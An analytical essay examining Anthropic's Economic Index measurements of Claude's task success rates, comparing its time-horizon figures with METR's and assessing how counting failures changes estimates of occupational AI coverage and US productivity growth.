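Anthropic attributes its longer horizons partly to users' corrections and their choice of tasks. Other differences also affect the comparison, and some of them lower Anthropic's figures relative to METR's. The last column of the table shows the probable effect of each difference.

| | METR | Anthropic | Effect on Anthropic's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tasks | METR, with the same set for every model | Users and businesses | Raises them if people avoid tasks that would fail |
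| Who judges success | A scoring program, with staff checking for cheating | Claude, from the transcript | Could raise or lower them |
| Who sets the task length | Mostly people timed doing the task | Claude, by estimate | Could raise or lower them |
| Whether a person helps | No | Yes in chat, but not within an API record | Raises the chat figure |
| How much work Claude can do | Many steps, including testing | One reply per API record | Lowers the API figure |
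| What counts as a long task | One connected piece of work | Everything in the transcript | Raises the chat figure |
| Shape of the line | Logistic in the logarithm of length | Straight in hours | Raises the API figure |

Judging is probably the least certain of these. In the earlier examples correcting the success rates, a classifier that passes 90% of real successes and 30% of real failures would measure 60% success when the true rate is 50%. API success is measured at about 60% for half-hour tasks, so the true 50% point would be half an hour instead of 3.5 hours. A stricter classifier, which passes 80% of successes and 10% of failures, would measure a true rate of 50% as 45%, which would put the true 50% point at around five hours.

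The same two classifiers would move the chat figure to about 10 or 24 hours, assuming the straight line holds. METR's scoring programs can also be wrong, but they can run the code, while Anthropic's classifier has to judge it from the transcript.

However, automated tests can also be more lenient. METR found in follow-up work that its agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole rather than with automated tests. Code can pass every test and still be too badly organised for a company to use. If Anthropic's classifier penalises such flaws, it could mark down work that would pass METR's automated tests.

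Claude's estimates of task length contain errors, but even perfect estimates would use a different standard from METR's. Anthropic asks Claude to assume that the professional already knows the background. METR's professionals start with little knowledge of the task, so METR thinks its times probably overstate how long an expert would need on the job. It says they are closer to the times of a new employee or a freelancer.

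For example, fixing a fault in a company's payment system might take the engineer who built it two hours and a newcomer four. Claude should estimate two hours, while METR would probably record closer to four. If Claude succeeded at half of such tasks, Anthropic's horizon would be two hours and METR's about four. Anthropic's figures are therefore shorter than they would be on METR's scale.

Long chats have the opposite effect, because Anthropic's time estimate covers everything in the transcript. If a user asked Claude for ten unrelated documents that would each take two hours to write, Anthropic would count 20 hours of work, while METR would count ten two-hour tasks. Few chats contain more than one task, but chats with several tasks may be more common among those with the longest estimated times.

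The kind of work also differs. About half of API records involve computing, compared with nearly all of METR's tasks, and chat ranges from coursework to meal plans. METR has found that horizons in other fields have grown similarly but differ greatly in length at any one time. It expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, and a single figure for chat averages over that variation.

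Ordinary workplace tasks can also give much shorter horizons than benchmarks do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared data from inside OpenAI and Google with estimates of METR-style horizons for the same models. At 80% success, the METR-style estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam derived the METR-style estimates from a general index of AI capabilities. But they suggest that studying real work does not by itself explain Anthropic's longer horizons. It is more likely that users helped Claude and chose which tasks to give it, and that the classifier was lenient.

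### Do longer tasks just give Claude more chances to fail?

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for METR's results in 2025. Perhaps an AI agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a task would take a person. A long task might have more steps, for example, with each step carrying the same risk of a fatal mistake. Success would then fall in the way that a radioactive substance decays, and the 50% time horizon would be its half-life:

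success rate = 2^(−*t* / *H*)

Here *t* is again the task length, and *H* is the half-life. If *H* is two hours, the AI succeeds at half of two-hour tasks, a quarter of four-hour tasks and an eighth of six-hour tasks. The success rate should be 80% for tasks about a third as long as the half-life, and approach 100% as tasks become very short.

Ord found that this fitted METR's data fairly well. Appel and colleagues do not run the same test on the API data, so the table compares their straight line with what a constant risk of failure would produce if the half-life were 3.5 hours.

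| Task length | Constant risk, 3.5-hour half-life | API line |
|---|---|---|
| Half an hour | 91% | about 60% |
| One hour | 82% | about 58% |
| 3.5 hours | 50% | 50% |
| Five hours | 37% | about 45% |

The API line is much flatter than it would be under a constant risk of failure. With a constant risk, Claude would fail at about one in eleven half-hour tasks, but its measured failure rate is four in ten. If you extend the lines back to tasks that take no time, success is only about 62% on the API and about 70% in chat. Neither line reaches 80%, so there is no 80% time horizon to compare with METR's.

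Most of the measured failures on the API must therefore come from something other than length. A slightly different model, which fits the data well, assumes that 38% of API requests count as failures whatever their length and the remaining 62% face a constant risk of failure, with a half-life of about 11 hours. It predicts success rates of 60% at half an hour, 50% at a little under 3.5 hours and 45% at five hours. With only two published data points, many other models would fit too, but any of them would have to account for the high failure rate on short tasks.

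Some of those failures may not be Claude's fault. An API record can end while a job is unfinished, and a request may lack a file or an instruction that Claude needs. The classifier may also mark good work as a failure. If it counts 80% of real successes and 10% of real failures as successes, the measured success rate can't exceed 80%, even on tasks Claude always gets right.

Tasks of the same length can also differ greatly in difficulty, as GPT-5's results on METR's two-hour tasks show. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half 20 hours. On half-hour tasks, overall success is 74%. On five-hour tasks, Claude fails at nearly all of the first group but completes most of the second, so overall success is still 42%. Success falls more slowly than it would with a single half-life because, once Claude is failing at most of the first group, any further decline comes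 mainly from the second.

Errors in Claude's time estimates are a less convincing explanation. With a half-life of 3.5 hours, success would be 60% on tasks of about 2.6 hours, so Claude would have to mistake tasks of that length for tasks of under an hour. In Anthropic's test on software jobs, Claude usually overestimated the length of short jobs instead.

### Why the API average falls below the line

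At 1.7 hours, the average length of an API record, the API line is at about 56%, although average success is only 49%.

The gap may arise because the line apparently gives every O\*NET task equal weight, however common it is. In a hypothetical set of ten tasks that each take 1.7 hours, fixing software errors has 10,000 records and a 41% success rate, while the other nine tasks have 1,000 records each and a 58% success rate. The average success rate is 56% over the ten tasks but 49% over the 19,000 records, because fixing software errors is only one of the ten tasks but accounts for more than half of the records.

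Counting every record equally could change the horizon a lot, though Appel and colleagues do not report that version. A straight line through 1.7 hours and 49%, with the same slope as the published one, would cross 50% at about 1.4 hours. This is a rough estimate because the slope might also change. But unless success rose with task length, the line would cross 50% before 1.7 hours, which is less than half the published figure and slightly below METR's estimate for Sonnet 4.5.

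METR also has to choose how to weight its tasks. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, but the whole family still counts for more than a single task.

### Using the two figures

The 3.5-hour figure is reasonable evidence that Claude could do some work that would take a professional several hours, even in a single API reply. It is a poor cutoff for deciding which tasks to give Claude, because success on the API line falls only from about 52% at three hours to 48% at four. A business would also need to consider how much harm a failure would do.

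The type of task can affect Claude's success far more than its length does. In chat, Claude succeeded 17 percentage points more often at everyday requests than at software requests. Based on the trend line for chat, a task would have to be about 16 hours longer to lower the success rate by that much.

The 19-hour figure is weaker. It supports the claim that success falls slowly with length over the range of tasks people commonly bring to chat. It doesn't show that Claude completes half of the 19-hour tasks it receives, or that a chat user can get five times as much work out of Claude as an API customer. Part of the ratio between 19 and 3.5 arises because the chat line is flatter, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Raising both lines by ten points would add three hours to the API horizon and more than nine to the chat horizon.

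Anthropic plans to keep tracking these horizons in later reports. A rise would be hard to interpret on its own, because people change what they ask for as models improve. If the reports gave success rates at fixed lengths, such as one, four and eight hours, as well as the 50% point, readers could see which lengths had enough data and whether short or long tasks had improved.

Anthropic and METR could also measure how much of the gap comes from how they judge and time tasks. METR already has Sonnet 4.5's attempts at its tasks, with scores and human times. Anthropic's classifier could read the transcripts of those attempts, judge whether each one succeeded and estimate how long a person would need. If the resulting horizon were 3.5 hours instead of two, the classifier alone could explain the difference between the API figure and METR's. If it stayed near two hours, the difference would more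 likely come from the tasks and how people use Claude.

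## What do the success rates change in estimates of AI's effect on jobs and productivity?

Appel and colleagues used the success rates to revise Anthropic's earlier estimates of how much of each occupation's work Claude can do and how much AI could add to US productivity growth. Accounting for failures changed which occupations looked most affected and lowered the growth estimate by a third to almost a half.

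### How much of a job can Claude do?

Anthropic's earlier measure counted how many of an occupation's O\*NET tasks appeared in its data. When Appel and colleagues pooled all the reports so far, 49% of occupations had at least a quarter of their tasks in the data, up from 36% in the first report. But this count doesn't account for how much of a worker's time each task takes or how often Claude succeeds at it.

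Effective AI coverage corrects for both. It estimates the share of a worker's day that goes on work Claude could do successfully:

effective AI coverage = sum over all tasks of (share of working time × success rate)

Tasks that don't appear in the Claude.ai data count as zero. The time shares combine Claude's estimates of how long each task takes with workers' answers to O\*NET surveys about how often they do it. The table shows the calculation for an invented job in a letting agency.

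| Task | Share of time | Claude's success rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering tenants' emails | 40% | 75% | 30% |
| Writing property listings | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Updating the accounts | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| Showing flats | 40% | not in the data | 0% |
| Whole job | 100% | | 44% |

Three of the four tasks appear in the data, so task coverage is 75%, but effective coverage is 44%. If the agent spent 70% of their time on emails and 10% on showing flats, effective coverage would rise to about 67% without any change in what Claude can do.

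The time shares matter a lot for data entry workers. Only two of their nine tasks appear in the data, but one of them, reading and entering data from source documents, takes up more of their time than any other task. Claude has a high success rate on it, so the occupation has one of the highest effective coverages. Radiologists also move up, because Claude has high success rates on their two biggest tasks, interpreting diagnostic images and writing reports on them. Microbiologists move down because the hands-on laboratory research that takes most of their time doesn't appear in the data, although half of their tasks do.

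Occupations with high task coverage mostly have lower effective coverage, partly because effective coverage also accounts for how often Claude fails. If 90% of a job's tasks appeared in the data, took 90% of the worker's time and had chat's average success rate of 67%, effective coverage would be 60%. An occupation's effective coverage can exceed its task coverage only if the covered tasks make up a larger share of the worker's time than of the job's tasks.

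A high effective coverage score also doesn't mean that Claude saves much time. Radiologists rank high, but Claude may barely speed up one of their main tasks. In its November 2025 productivity study, Anthropic estimated that AI cut the time spent checking diagnostic images by only 20%, probably because experts already do it quickly. The score also depends on a classifier's judgment of whether Claude succeeded, and a transcript may not reveal that a scan was misread.

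Appel and colleagues' main caveat is that a conversation can match a job task without replacing any work on the job. They think Claude probably replaces manual work for data entry clerks. But when a conversation matches a teacher's task of giving lectures, it is unclear whether any teacher lectures less, because the user might be a student who missed the class or an adult curious about the subject.

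Anthropic partly addressed this in a March 2026 study of the labour market. Its new measure, observed exposure, counts only tasks with enough work-related use, and gives full weight to automated use but half weight to use in which people work alongside Claude. Anthropic does not list the success rate among the measure's inputs. Computer programmers score highest, at 75%, and data entry keyers score 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, score zero.

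Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022. Young people started jobs in exposed occupations at a rate 14% lower than in 2022, a drop that was only just statistically significant. Anthropic tested whether exposure predicts changes in employment, but not whether adding success rates would improve the prediction. Outside researchers could test this by calculating exposure with and without the success rates and seeing which version better matches later hiring.

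### Which tasks would be left for people?

Appel and colleagues also considered what jobs would look like without the tasks in the Claude data. O\*NET doesn't list the schooling each task needs, so they used the education levels of whole occupations to train a model that predicts it from the task's wording. The tasks in the Claude data needed an average of 14.4 years of schooling, compared with 13.2 for all tasks in the economy. Removing them would leave work that needs less schooling on average, an effect known as deskilling.

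Travel agents, for example, would no longer plan tours but would still print tickets and collect payments. Property managers, by contrast, would lose routine record-keeping but still handle negotiations and board meetings.

This exercise ignores success rates and removes a task completely whether Claude succeeds at it 90% of the time or 30%. Appel and colleagues point out that Claude struggles most with the most complex tasks, which could make skilled professionals more valuable because they can judge its work. In chat, though, Claude's success rate is only four percentage points lower on college-level tasks than on tasks below high-school level. Weighting tasks by success rate would leave about a third of the covered work with people, but it would barely change the balance between skilled and unskilled tasks.

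### Where the 1.8-point forecast came from

In the November 2025 study, Anthropic estimated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points to annual US labour productivity growth for ten years. Labour productivity, or output per unit of work, had been growing by about 1.8% a year since 2019, so the increase would roughly double its growth rate.

The calculation uses Hulten's theorem, which Acemoglu (2024) explains as multiplying the share of tasks that AI automates by the average cost saving. If a task accounts for 1% of the economy's costs and becomes 10% cheaper, the whole economy becomes about 0.1% more productive. Acemoglu has used the same theorem to forecast much smaller effects than the report does.

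Anthropic applied this to every O\*NET task:

total gain = sum over all tasks of (occupation's share of US wages × task's share of working time × logarithm of the speedup)

Claude estimated the share of working time spent on each task, for example that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code. The wage shares came from official statistics, and the speedups came from 100,000 Claude.ai conversations. Tasks that did not appear in the conversations counted as having no gain.

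Suppose the workers in an occupation earn 2% of all US wages and spend a quarter of their time on a task that AI makes five times faster. The natural logarithm of 5 is about 1.6, so the task adds 0.02 × 0.25 × 1.6, or 0.8%, to national productivity, which is 0.08 percentage points a year over ten years. Software developers contributed the most to Anthropic's total, at 19%, followed by general managers at about 6%.

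Anthropic described the result as an exercise, not a prediction. The estimate assumes that the whole US economy adopts AI within ten years, which may be too optimistic, but also that AI never improves beyond the models of late 2025, which is already out of date.

### What counting failures takes off

In January, Appel and colleagues repeated the calculation with a million conversations and again got 1.8 points. API data gave the same result, because larger speedups made up for the narrower range of tasks. They then multiplied each task's time saving by its success rate before adding up the tasks. They also combined this adjustment with a test of what happens when the tasks in a job can't easily replace one another.

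| Added US labour productivity growth per year | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| Speedups alone | 1.8 points | 1.8 points |
| Adjusted for success | 1.2 points | 1.0 points |
| Adjusted for success, with tasks that can't easily replace one another | 0.8 points | 0.6 points |

Multiplying 1.8 by the average success rate of 67% gives the Claude.ai result. On the API, the same calculation with the average of 49% would give 0.9 points instead of 1.0. The forecast weights tasks by wages and working time, not by number of requests, so a very common task with a low success rate counts for less than it does in the average.

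Even one extra percentage point of productivity growth a year would be a large effect. Appel and colleagues note that US productivity would then grow about as fast as it did around 2000. After ten years, output per unit of work would be about 10% higher than without AI, compared with 19% higher under the original forecast.

Excluding rare tasks changes the forecast more than adjusting for success does. Appel and colleagues included only tasks with at least 200 conversations. If they had included every task that met the privacy minimum of 15 conversations, the forecast before adjusting for success would have been roughly 5 points a year. The cutoff lowers the forecast by more than 3 points, while adjusting for success lowers the Claude.ai forecast by 0.6.

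The cutoff has such a large effect because the formula doesn't account for how often people use Claude for a task. About 60,000 of the million conversations involved fixing software errors, but a task with only 15 conversations counts just as fully, as if everyone whose job includes it already used AI for it every time. That seems far too generous. But a strict cutoff leaves out tasks that AI could speed up if more people used it for them.

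Appel and colleagues say they chose 200 because it reproduced the earlier result. The second 1.8 therefore doesn't independently confirm the first.

### When one task holds up the rest

Speeding up part of a job may do little to speed up the whole job. Appel and colleagues give the example of teachers, who may prepare lessons faster with AI but spend just as long with their students.

Economists describe how easily one task can stand in for another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, written σ. When σ is below 1, tasks are complements, so the slow ones become bottlenecks. When it is above 1, workers can gain by concentrating on the tasks that AI speeds up most. Appel and colleagues calculate the speedup for a whole occupation as:

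occupation's speedup = (sum over tasks of time share × speedup^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (σ − 1)/σ

At σ = 1, the formula becomes the logarithmic one behind the 1.8-point forecast.

In this example, a teacher spends 10 hours a week planning lessons and 30 hours in class, and AI makes planning five times faster. The last column applies Appel and colleagues' success adjustment with a 67% success rate.

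| Elasticity (σ) | Teacher's productivity gain | Gain after adjusting for success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 20% |
| 1 | 50% | 31% |
| 1.5 | 63% | 36% |

Planning now takes two hours instead of ten, so the teacher can do the old 40-hour week's work in 32 hours, a 25% gain in productivity. To get the 50% gain, the teacher would have to keep planning for 10 hours and produce five times as many lesson plans. The extra plans would also have to be useful, and few schools need that many.

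In this formula, an elasticity of 0.5 gives the time saved when people keep doing the same mix of work. That makes it a natural starting point for many jobs, as well as a pessimistic case. Programmers may be different, since companies often have a long list of software they want to build.

At σ = 0.5, the national forecast is 0.7 to 0.9 points a year before adjusting for success. The adjustment lowers this only slightly, to 0.8 points for Claude.ai and 0.6 for the API. As the example shows, a somewhat slower AI hardly changes the total once planning takes only two of the teacher's 32 hours, because most of the remaining time is in the classroom. At σ = 1.5, the forecast before adjusting for success rises to between 2.2 and 2.6 points.

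Bottlenecks could also be good for workers. Appel and colleagues cite an argument by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb that partial automation can raise people's incomes, because the tasks that AI can't do become more valuable. The gain would last until AI could do the whole job.

### What a failed task costs

The success adjustment is mild because it scales the logarithm of the speedup, not the speedup itself. Suppose Claude cuts a 60-minute task to 10 minutes, a sixfold speedup, and succeeds 67% of the time. Appel and colleagues multiply the logarithm of 6 by 0.67, which is equivalent to a 3.3-fold speedup. The average task would then take about 18 minutes.

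That is hard to reconcile with having to redo every failure by hand, which would make the speedup only twofold. Every task would take 10 minutes with Claude, and a third would take another 60 minutes without it, for an average of about 30 minutes.

| Assumption | Average time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude always succeeds | 10 minutes | 6.0 |
| Appel and colleagues' adjustment | 18 minutes | 3.3 |
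| People do the failures by hand and lose no time on Claude's attempt | 27 minutes | 2.3 |
| People redo the failures by hand after Claude's attempt | 30 minutes | 2.0 |
| The same, plus five minutes checking every result | 35 minutes | 1.7 |

The gap widens as Claude gets faster. If people redo every failure, a 67% success rate limits the speedup to about threefold even if Claude takes no time at all, because people still do a third of the work by hand. The logarithmic adjustment has no such limit, and turns a 100-fold speedup into a 22-fold one.

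If every task in the forecast were like this one and people redid every task Claude failed, the Claude.ai figure would fall from 1.2 points to about 0.7, and the API figure from 1.0 to about 0.5. Real tasks vary too much for these figures to be forecasts, but they show that the extra work each failure creates could matter as much as how often Claude fails.

Appel and colleagues defend their adjustment in a footnote, arguing that a task may have many parts and that workers may use AI only on the parts where it is effective. Someone writing a market report might have Claude summarise the sources and draft the text, but check the figures and write the recommendations themselves. The success rate then represents the share of the task that AI speeds up, without anyone having to redo work.

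This sensibly describes how careful people use AI, but it doesn't fit the success rate very well. The classifier marks a conversation as a failure when someone asked Claude for help and didn't get it. If workers had known which parts would fail, they wouldn't have brought them to Claude, and the failures wouldn't be in the data.

The defence also doesn't fully explain the 3.3-fold speedup. If Claude makes two thirds of the work six times faster and people do the rest at the usual pace, the whole task takes about 27 minutes, a 2.3-fold speedup. To reach 3.3, people would have to do more of the parts that Claude speeds up, like the teacher writing extra lesson plans.

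Assuming that every failed task must be redone from scratch is too harsh, since some failures need only a small fix or another automatic attempt. For most tasks, the true effect of failures probably lies between the two calculations, and closer to the harsher one when a failure is hard to repair.

### Time spent checking

People also have to check successful work, because they don't know in advance which results are wrong. Appel and colleagues introduced the success adjustment in response to the criticism that workers must validate what AI produces, but the adjustment is based only on how often Claude fails. If Claude succeeded every time and people still spent 20 minutes checking each result, the adjustment would not lower the estimate.

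In the example above, Claude would stop saving time once checking took 30 minutes per task. Checking a letter that takes two minutes to read would barely reduce the time saved, but checking a contract or a security-critical program could take longer than the time Claude saves.

The time savings behind the forecast also leave out any checking that people do after the conversation ends. The randomised trials that Anthropic cites avoid much of this problem, because they compare how much people get done with and without AI, and the time people spend fixing its mistakes counts against it. Those trials found time savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and one found that AI slowed people down.

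If the forecast used the trials' savings instead of Claude's average of about 80%, it would fall from 1.8 points a year to roughly 0.9 with a 56% saving on the same tasks, and to roughly 0.2 with a 14% saving. These figures need no separate adjustment for success because the trials' savings already reflect the effect of failures. But the trials covered only a few kinds of work and mostly used older models.

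More recently, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical employees would need half of their working week to read everything their Claude agents produced. They describe human attention as the bottleneck. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, which suggests that they don't read all of the output.

Employees spend about 22% of their time managing Claude agents, over twice as much as a year before, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which relays an account in the Guardian. Managing includes both giving instructions and checking work. Claude's time estimates already include some of this time, so subtracting the whole 22% from the savings would count that part twice.

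Checking AI output has not cancelled out the productivity gains at Anthropic, where Wilmers and colleagues found that the same employees produced more as they adopted new AI tools. But Anthropic makes the tools, its staff know them unusually well, and writing more code or processing more contracts doesn't always create more value. Outside researchers quoted by the Guardian also questioned the company's motives for publishing the findings shortly before an expected stock market listing.

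US adults who use AI at work report smaller time savings than Anthropic staff do. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked both groups about tasks that suit AI well. Among the US adults, 26% said that such a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59% of Anthropic staff.

Claude's estimates are much closer to the staff's answers. In the November 2025 study, Claude estimated a time saving of 84% for the median conversation, so more than half of conversations would have passed the survey's threshold. People may misjudge their own time savings, and the survey covered all AI products, but the difference is another reason to think that the speedups behind the 1.8 points are too large for most workplaces.

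### How economists have responded

Economists disagree mainly about how much time AI saves when it works, and the success adjustment does not settle that. *The AI Productivity Gap* (Adhikari, 2026) compares Anthropic's forecast with Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by about 0.06 points a year. Both use Hulten's theorem and the same kind of task data, yet Adhikari finds that their results differ by a factor of roughly 16.

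Acemoglu's figure is for total factor productivity, which measures how much the economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Anthropic's 1.8 points of labour productivity correspond to about 1.1 points of total factor productivity. The labour figure is higher because Anthropic's model assumes that businesses invest more as AI makes them more productive, which further raises output per worker. The success-adjusted forecasts come to about 0.6 and 0.7 points of total factor productivity, still ten to twelve times Acemoglu's estimate.

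Adhikari attributes almost all of the gap to the speedups. Acemoglu averaged two experiments, one on professional writing and one on customer service, to get a time saving of about 27%, while Anthropic's data imply that tasks become many times faster. Adhikari suggests three reasons for the difference. People bring Claude the tasks it does best, Claude is not an independent judge of its own contribution, and models have improved since the experiments of 2022 and 2023. All three probably contribute.

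The share of work that AI affects also differs, though less. Acemoglu assumes that only about a quarter of the tasks AI could do are worth giving to it at current costs, which leaves tasks that account for around 5% of US wages. Adhikari puts Anthropic's share at 18% to 20%, but with an 80% time saving, that share would produce a forecast of about three points a year. A forecast of 1.8 points requires a share closer to 11%, about twice Acemoglu's.

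Ara Kharazian, an economist at Ramp, which tracks what businesses spend on AI, told Fortune (2026) that AI labs had yet to build anything beyond coding agents that meaningfully raised most white-collar workers' productivity. The forecast also assumes universal adoption, but in August 2026, 56.1% of the businesses Ramp tracks paid for AI tools, up only 0.4 percentage points from July.

If AI were already raising national productivity, the industries that use it most should show the largest gains. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, tested six measures of how exposed industries are to AI, including one built from about two million Claude conversations. None predicted which industries' productivity accelerated. The industry data end in 2024, before the models in the January report existed, so the result is evidence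 against claims that AI had already caused a boom, but little evidence about the next ten years.

Anthropic's later work puts less weight on a single number. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models what could happen by 2030 under different assumptions about AI's progress. Peter McCrory, a lead author of the January report, co-wrote it. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual GDP growth. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and GDP grows by 15% a year. These outcomes differ far more than the January forecasts with and without task failures, mainly because the scenarios let AI improve while the January forecasts hold it at its November 2025 level.

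## Do other studies and later data show the same pattern?

Researchers who measured success in other ways also found that AI does worse on longer or more complex tasks. In a large study where people judged the work, success fell slightly faster with task length than it did in Claude.ai chats, but less than half as fast as on the API. Anthropic's later figures suggest Claude's success rate in chat had risen to about 70% by February 2026. The users and their tasks had also changed, so it is hard to tell how much of that rise came from better models.

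### Experienced workers as judges

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested 41 language models on text-based work from the O\*NET list. They used GPT-4 to select tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time, then collected about 12,000 specific examples covering 6,648 of those tasks. Five models attempted each example. People with experience of the work rated every answer from 1 to 9 from a manager's point of view. A score of 7 or more meant the answer was usable without edits.

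The models reached that standard 60% of the time. From that average, making a task ten times as long lowered success by about 6.6 percentage points. We can compare this with the Economic Index's results for the tenfold increase from half an hour to five hours. The chat figure below uses the earlier estimate of about one point per hour.

| Measurement | Who judged success | Fall from half-hour to five-hour tasks |
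|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai, November 2025 | Claude | about 5 points |
| Mertens and colleagues | Experienced workers | about 7 points |
| API, November 2025 | Claude | about 15 points |

This is good evidence that Anthropic's method alone does not explain the decline. Users did not choose these tasks, and no AI model graded the answers. Mertens and colleagues also used the length of each example, whereas Appel and colleagues compared averages for whole O\*NET tasks.

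Mertens and colleagues analysed each family of occupations separately and found a statistically significant decline in only about half of them, where a tenfold increase in task length lowered success by between 3.5 and 9.7 points. In the other half, they could not distinguish the effect from zero. Average success also varied, from 50% on legal tasks to 69% on the text-based parts of installation and repair work. When they controlled for factors such as occupation, model and the workers' backgrounds, the overall decline shrank slightly, to between 4 and 6 points.

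One possible reason for the variation is that long tasks differ in how much each step depends on the one before. If Claude writes ten separate product descriptions, a mistake in one doesn't affect the others, but an early mistake in a ten-part program can break everything that follows. Mertens and colleagues show that the slope can be interpreted as a measure of these dependent steps, though their results don't rely on that interpretation.

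They also found a much flatter slope than METR did. METR's tasks are mostly software and research problems with automatic scoring, so they may contain longer chains of dependent steps.

Some of the flatness may come from errors in the task lengths. Workers reported how long each task would take, while METR mostly timed people doing the work. Random errors in those reports would flatten the curve, as they can with Claude's estimates. But the same worker supplied both the length and the ratings, and someone who saw a task as large might have held the answer to a higher standard, which would make the curve steeper.

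### How good does the work have to be?

The success rate in Mertens and colleagues' study depends heavily on the standard. The models' answers were usable without edits 60% of the time, matched or exceeded an average worker's quality 50% of the time, and exceeded it 27% of the time. Anthropic's classifier has only one standard, and the published rates don't show how strict it is compared with these three.

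Anthropic has found an even wider range in its own products. Among Claude Code sessions that produced code, 34% of those by software professionals met Anthropic's strictest standard for success, which requires evidence such as passing tests, and 89% were at least partially successful. For people in other occupations, the figures were 29% and 88%.

A 67% success rate in chat could therefore reflect the same quality of work as a much higher or lower rate in another study. It is safer to compare how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, although the standard for success can affect that too. When Mertens and colleagues counted only answers better than an average worker's as successes, a tenfold increase in task length lowered the success rate by only about 4 percentage points, partly because the rate was already low.

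### Conversations with other AI models

Microsoft researchers measured success in real conversations before Anthropic did. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (*Working with AI*, 2025) studied about 200,000 US conversations with Bing Copilot from January to September 2024. Half were a random sample, and in the other half the user had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. A language model judged whether Copilot had completed the user's task.

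Copilot did best at writing, communicating and explaining things, and worst at generating images and analysing data. This ranking combines the completion rate with how much of each kind of work Copilot could handle. Like the gap between Claude's success on software and on everyday requests, it shows that success depends on the type of work. It doesn't show whether Copilot did worse when the data analysis was harder.

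The study does help show how well a model's judgments match people's, a question Appel and colleagues leave open. Across kinds of work, completion rates and the share of thumbs-up reactions had a correlation above 0.75, so the model tended to classify more tasks as completed in activities that users rated highly.

Agreement on individual conversations was much weaker. Tomlinson and colleagues cite a test of their classifier on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations. The test measured agreement using kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.29 and 0.12 between the model and people, and only 0.25 between people.

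In their test on chats, Appel and colleagues compared a classifier's judgments with those of a single researcher. If two people often disagree about whether a conversation succeeded, agreement with one person is weak evidence that the classifier is right.

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, come closer to testing the link with complexity. They sampled about 27,000 WildChat conversations from May 2023 to July 2025, all with versions of ChatGPT. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated each task's complexity from 1 to 5. Two other Claude models and GPT-5.4 then looked for signs of failure, and Claude Opus 4.6 used their notes to reach a verdict. Removing two large groups of near-identical requests left about 21,000 conversations for the main analysis.

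Success was less common on more complex tasks, even after controlling for the number of turns, the subject and the user's skill with AI. In this study Claude was judging another company's models, so the decline doesn't depend on Claude grading its own answers. The models that rated complexity were also different from those that rated success, which makes it less likely that one misreading affected both ratings. But they were mostly Claude models reading the same transcripts, so they may have made similar mistakes.

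Potts and Sudhof also found that failures on complex tasks were less likely to be visible. They call a failure visible when the user shows that something went wrong, such as by correcting the AI. For example, a user who asks for a statistical analysis and gets a polished report based on the wrong test may thank the AI and leave, whereas someone who asks for a 200-word summary and gets 600 words is more likely to complain.

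This supports the earlier concern that Anthropic's classifier may miss more failures on hard tasks, which would hide part of the decline in success. The effect could be modest, since a careful model can find some failures that the user never mentions, and Potts and Sudhof's method depends on this ability.

Potts and Sudhof's results seem to contradict Anthropic's in one respect. They found failures in 64% of conversations with the most skilled users and 24% of those with the least skilled, while Anthropic found that its longer-standing users succeeded more often. Task choice explains part of the difference. The most skilled users brought tasks with an average complexity of 3.1, compared with 1.5 for the least skilled, and skill predicted more success once Potts and Sudhof controlled for complexity and the number of turns.

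The definition of success also matters. Potts and Sudhof count a conversation as a success only if it contains no sign of failure. If Claude writes a broken formula and fixes it after the user points out the error, Potts and Sudhof would record a failure, while Anthropic's classifier would probably record a success. Their definition also makes long conversations look worse, because each extra turn is another chance for something to go wrong.

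### Matching a professional

For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

The October score came a few weeks before Anthropic measured 67% success in chat. Both numbers can be right, because a chat user can ask for one paragraph, correct it twice and leave satisfied, while an agent on the Remote Labor Index has to deliver a whole project that a client would accept in place of a professional's. That benchmark's scores show how often agents succeed at demanding work, but a single score doesn't show how success changes with difficulty.

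OpenAI's GDPval also compares AI's output with people's work, in 44 US occupations. Mertens and colleagues consider it the closest study to their own, though theirs covers far more tasks and tests whether an answer is usable, not whether it is better than a person's.

A comparison with people can hide the effect of difficulty, because people also do worse on hard tasks. Suppose an AI produces acceptable work on 80% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, while professionals manage 90% and 60%. The AI is ten points behind on both, even though its success rate is 30 points lower on the hard tasks. An employer choosing between them may care most about the ten-point gap, but someone who needs the work to be right will care that the AI fails half of the hard tasks.

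### Claude's success rate in February 2026

The March 2026 report contains the next measurement of success in chat. Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), an outside summary, lists success rates of 66.7% for people who had signed up in the previous six months and 73.1% for everyone else.

In its summary, Anthropic describes the longer-standing users' advantage as 10%. This is a relative difference, since 73.1% is about a tenth higher than 66.7%. The gap is 6.4 percentage points, a little more than the 5 points in Anthropic's simplest regression.

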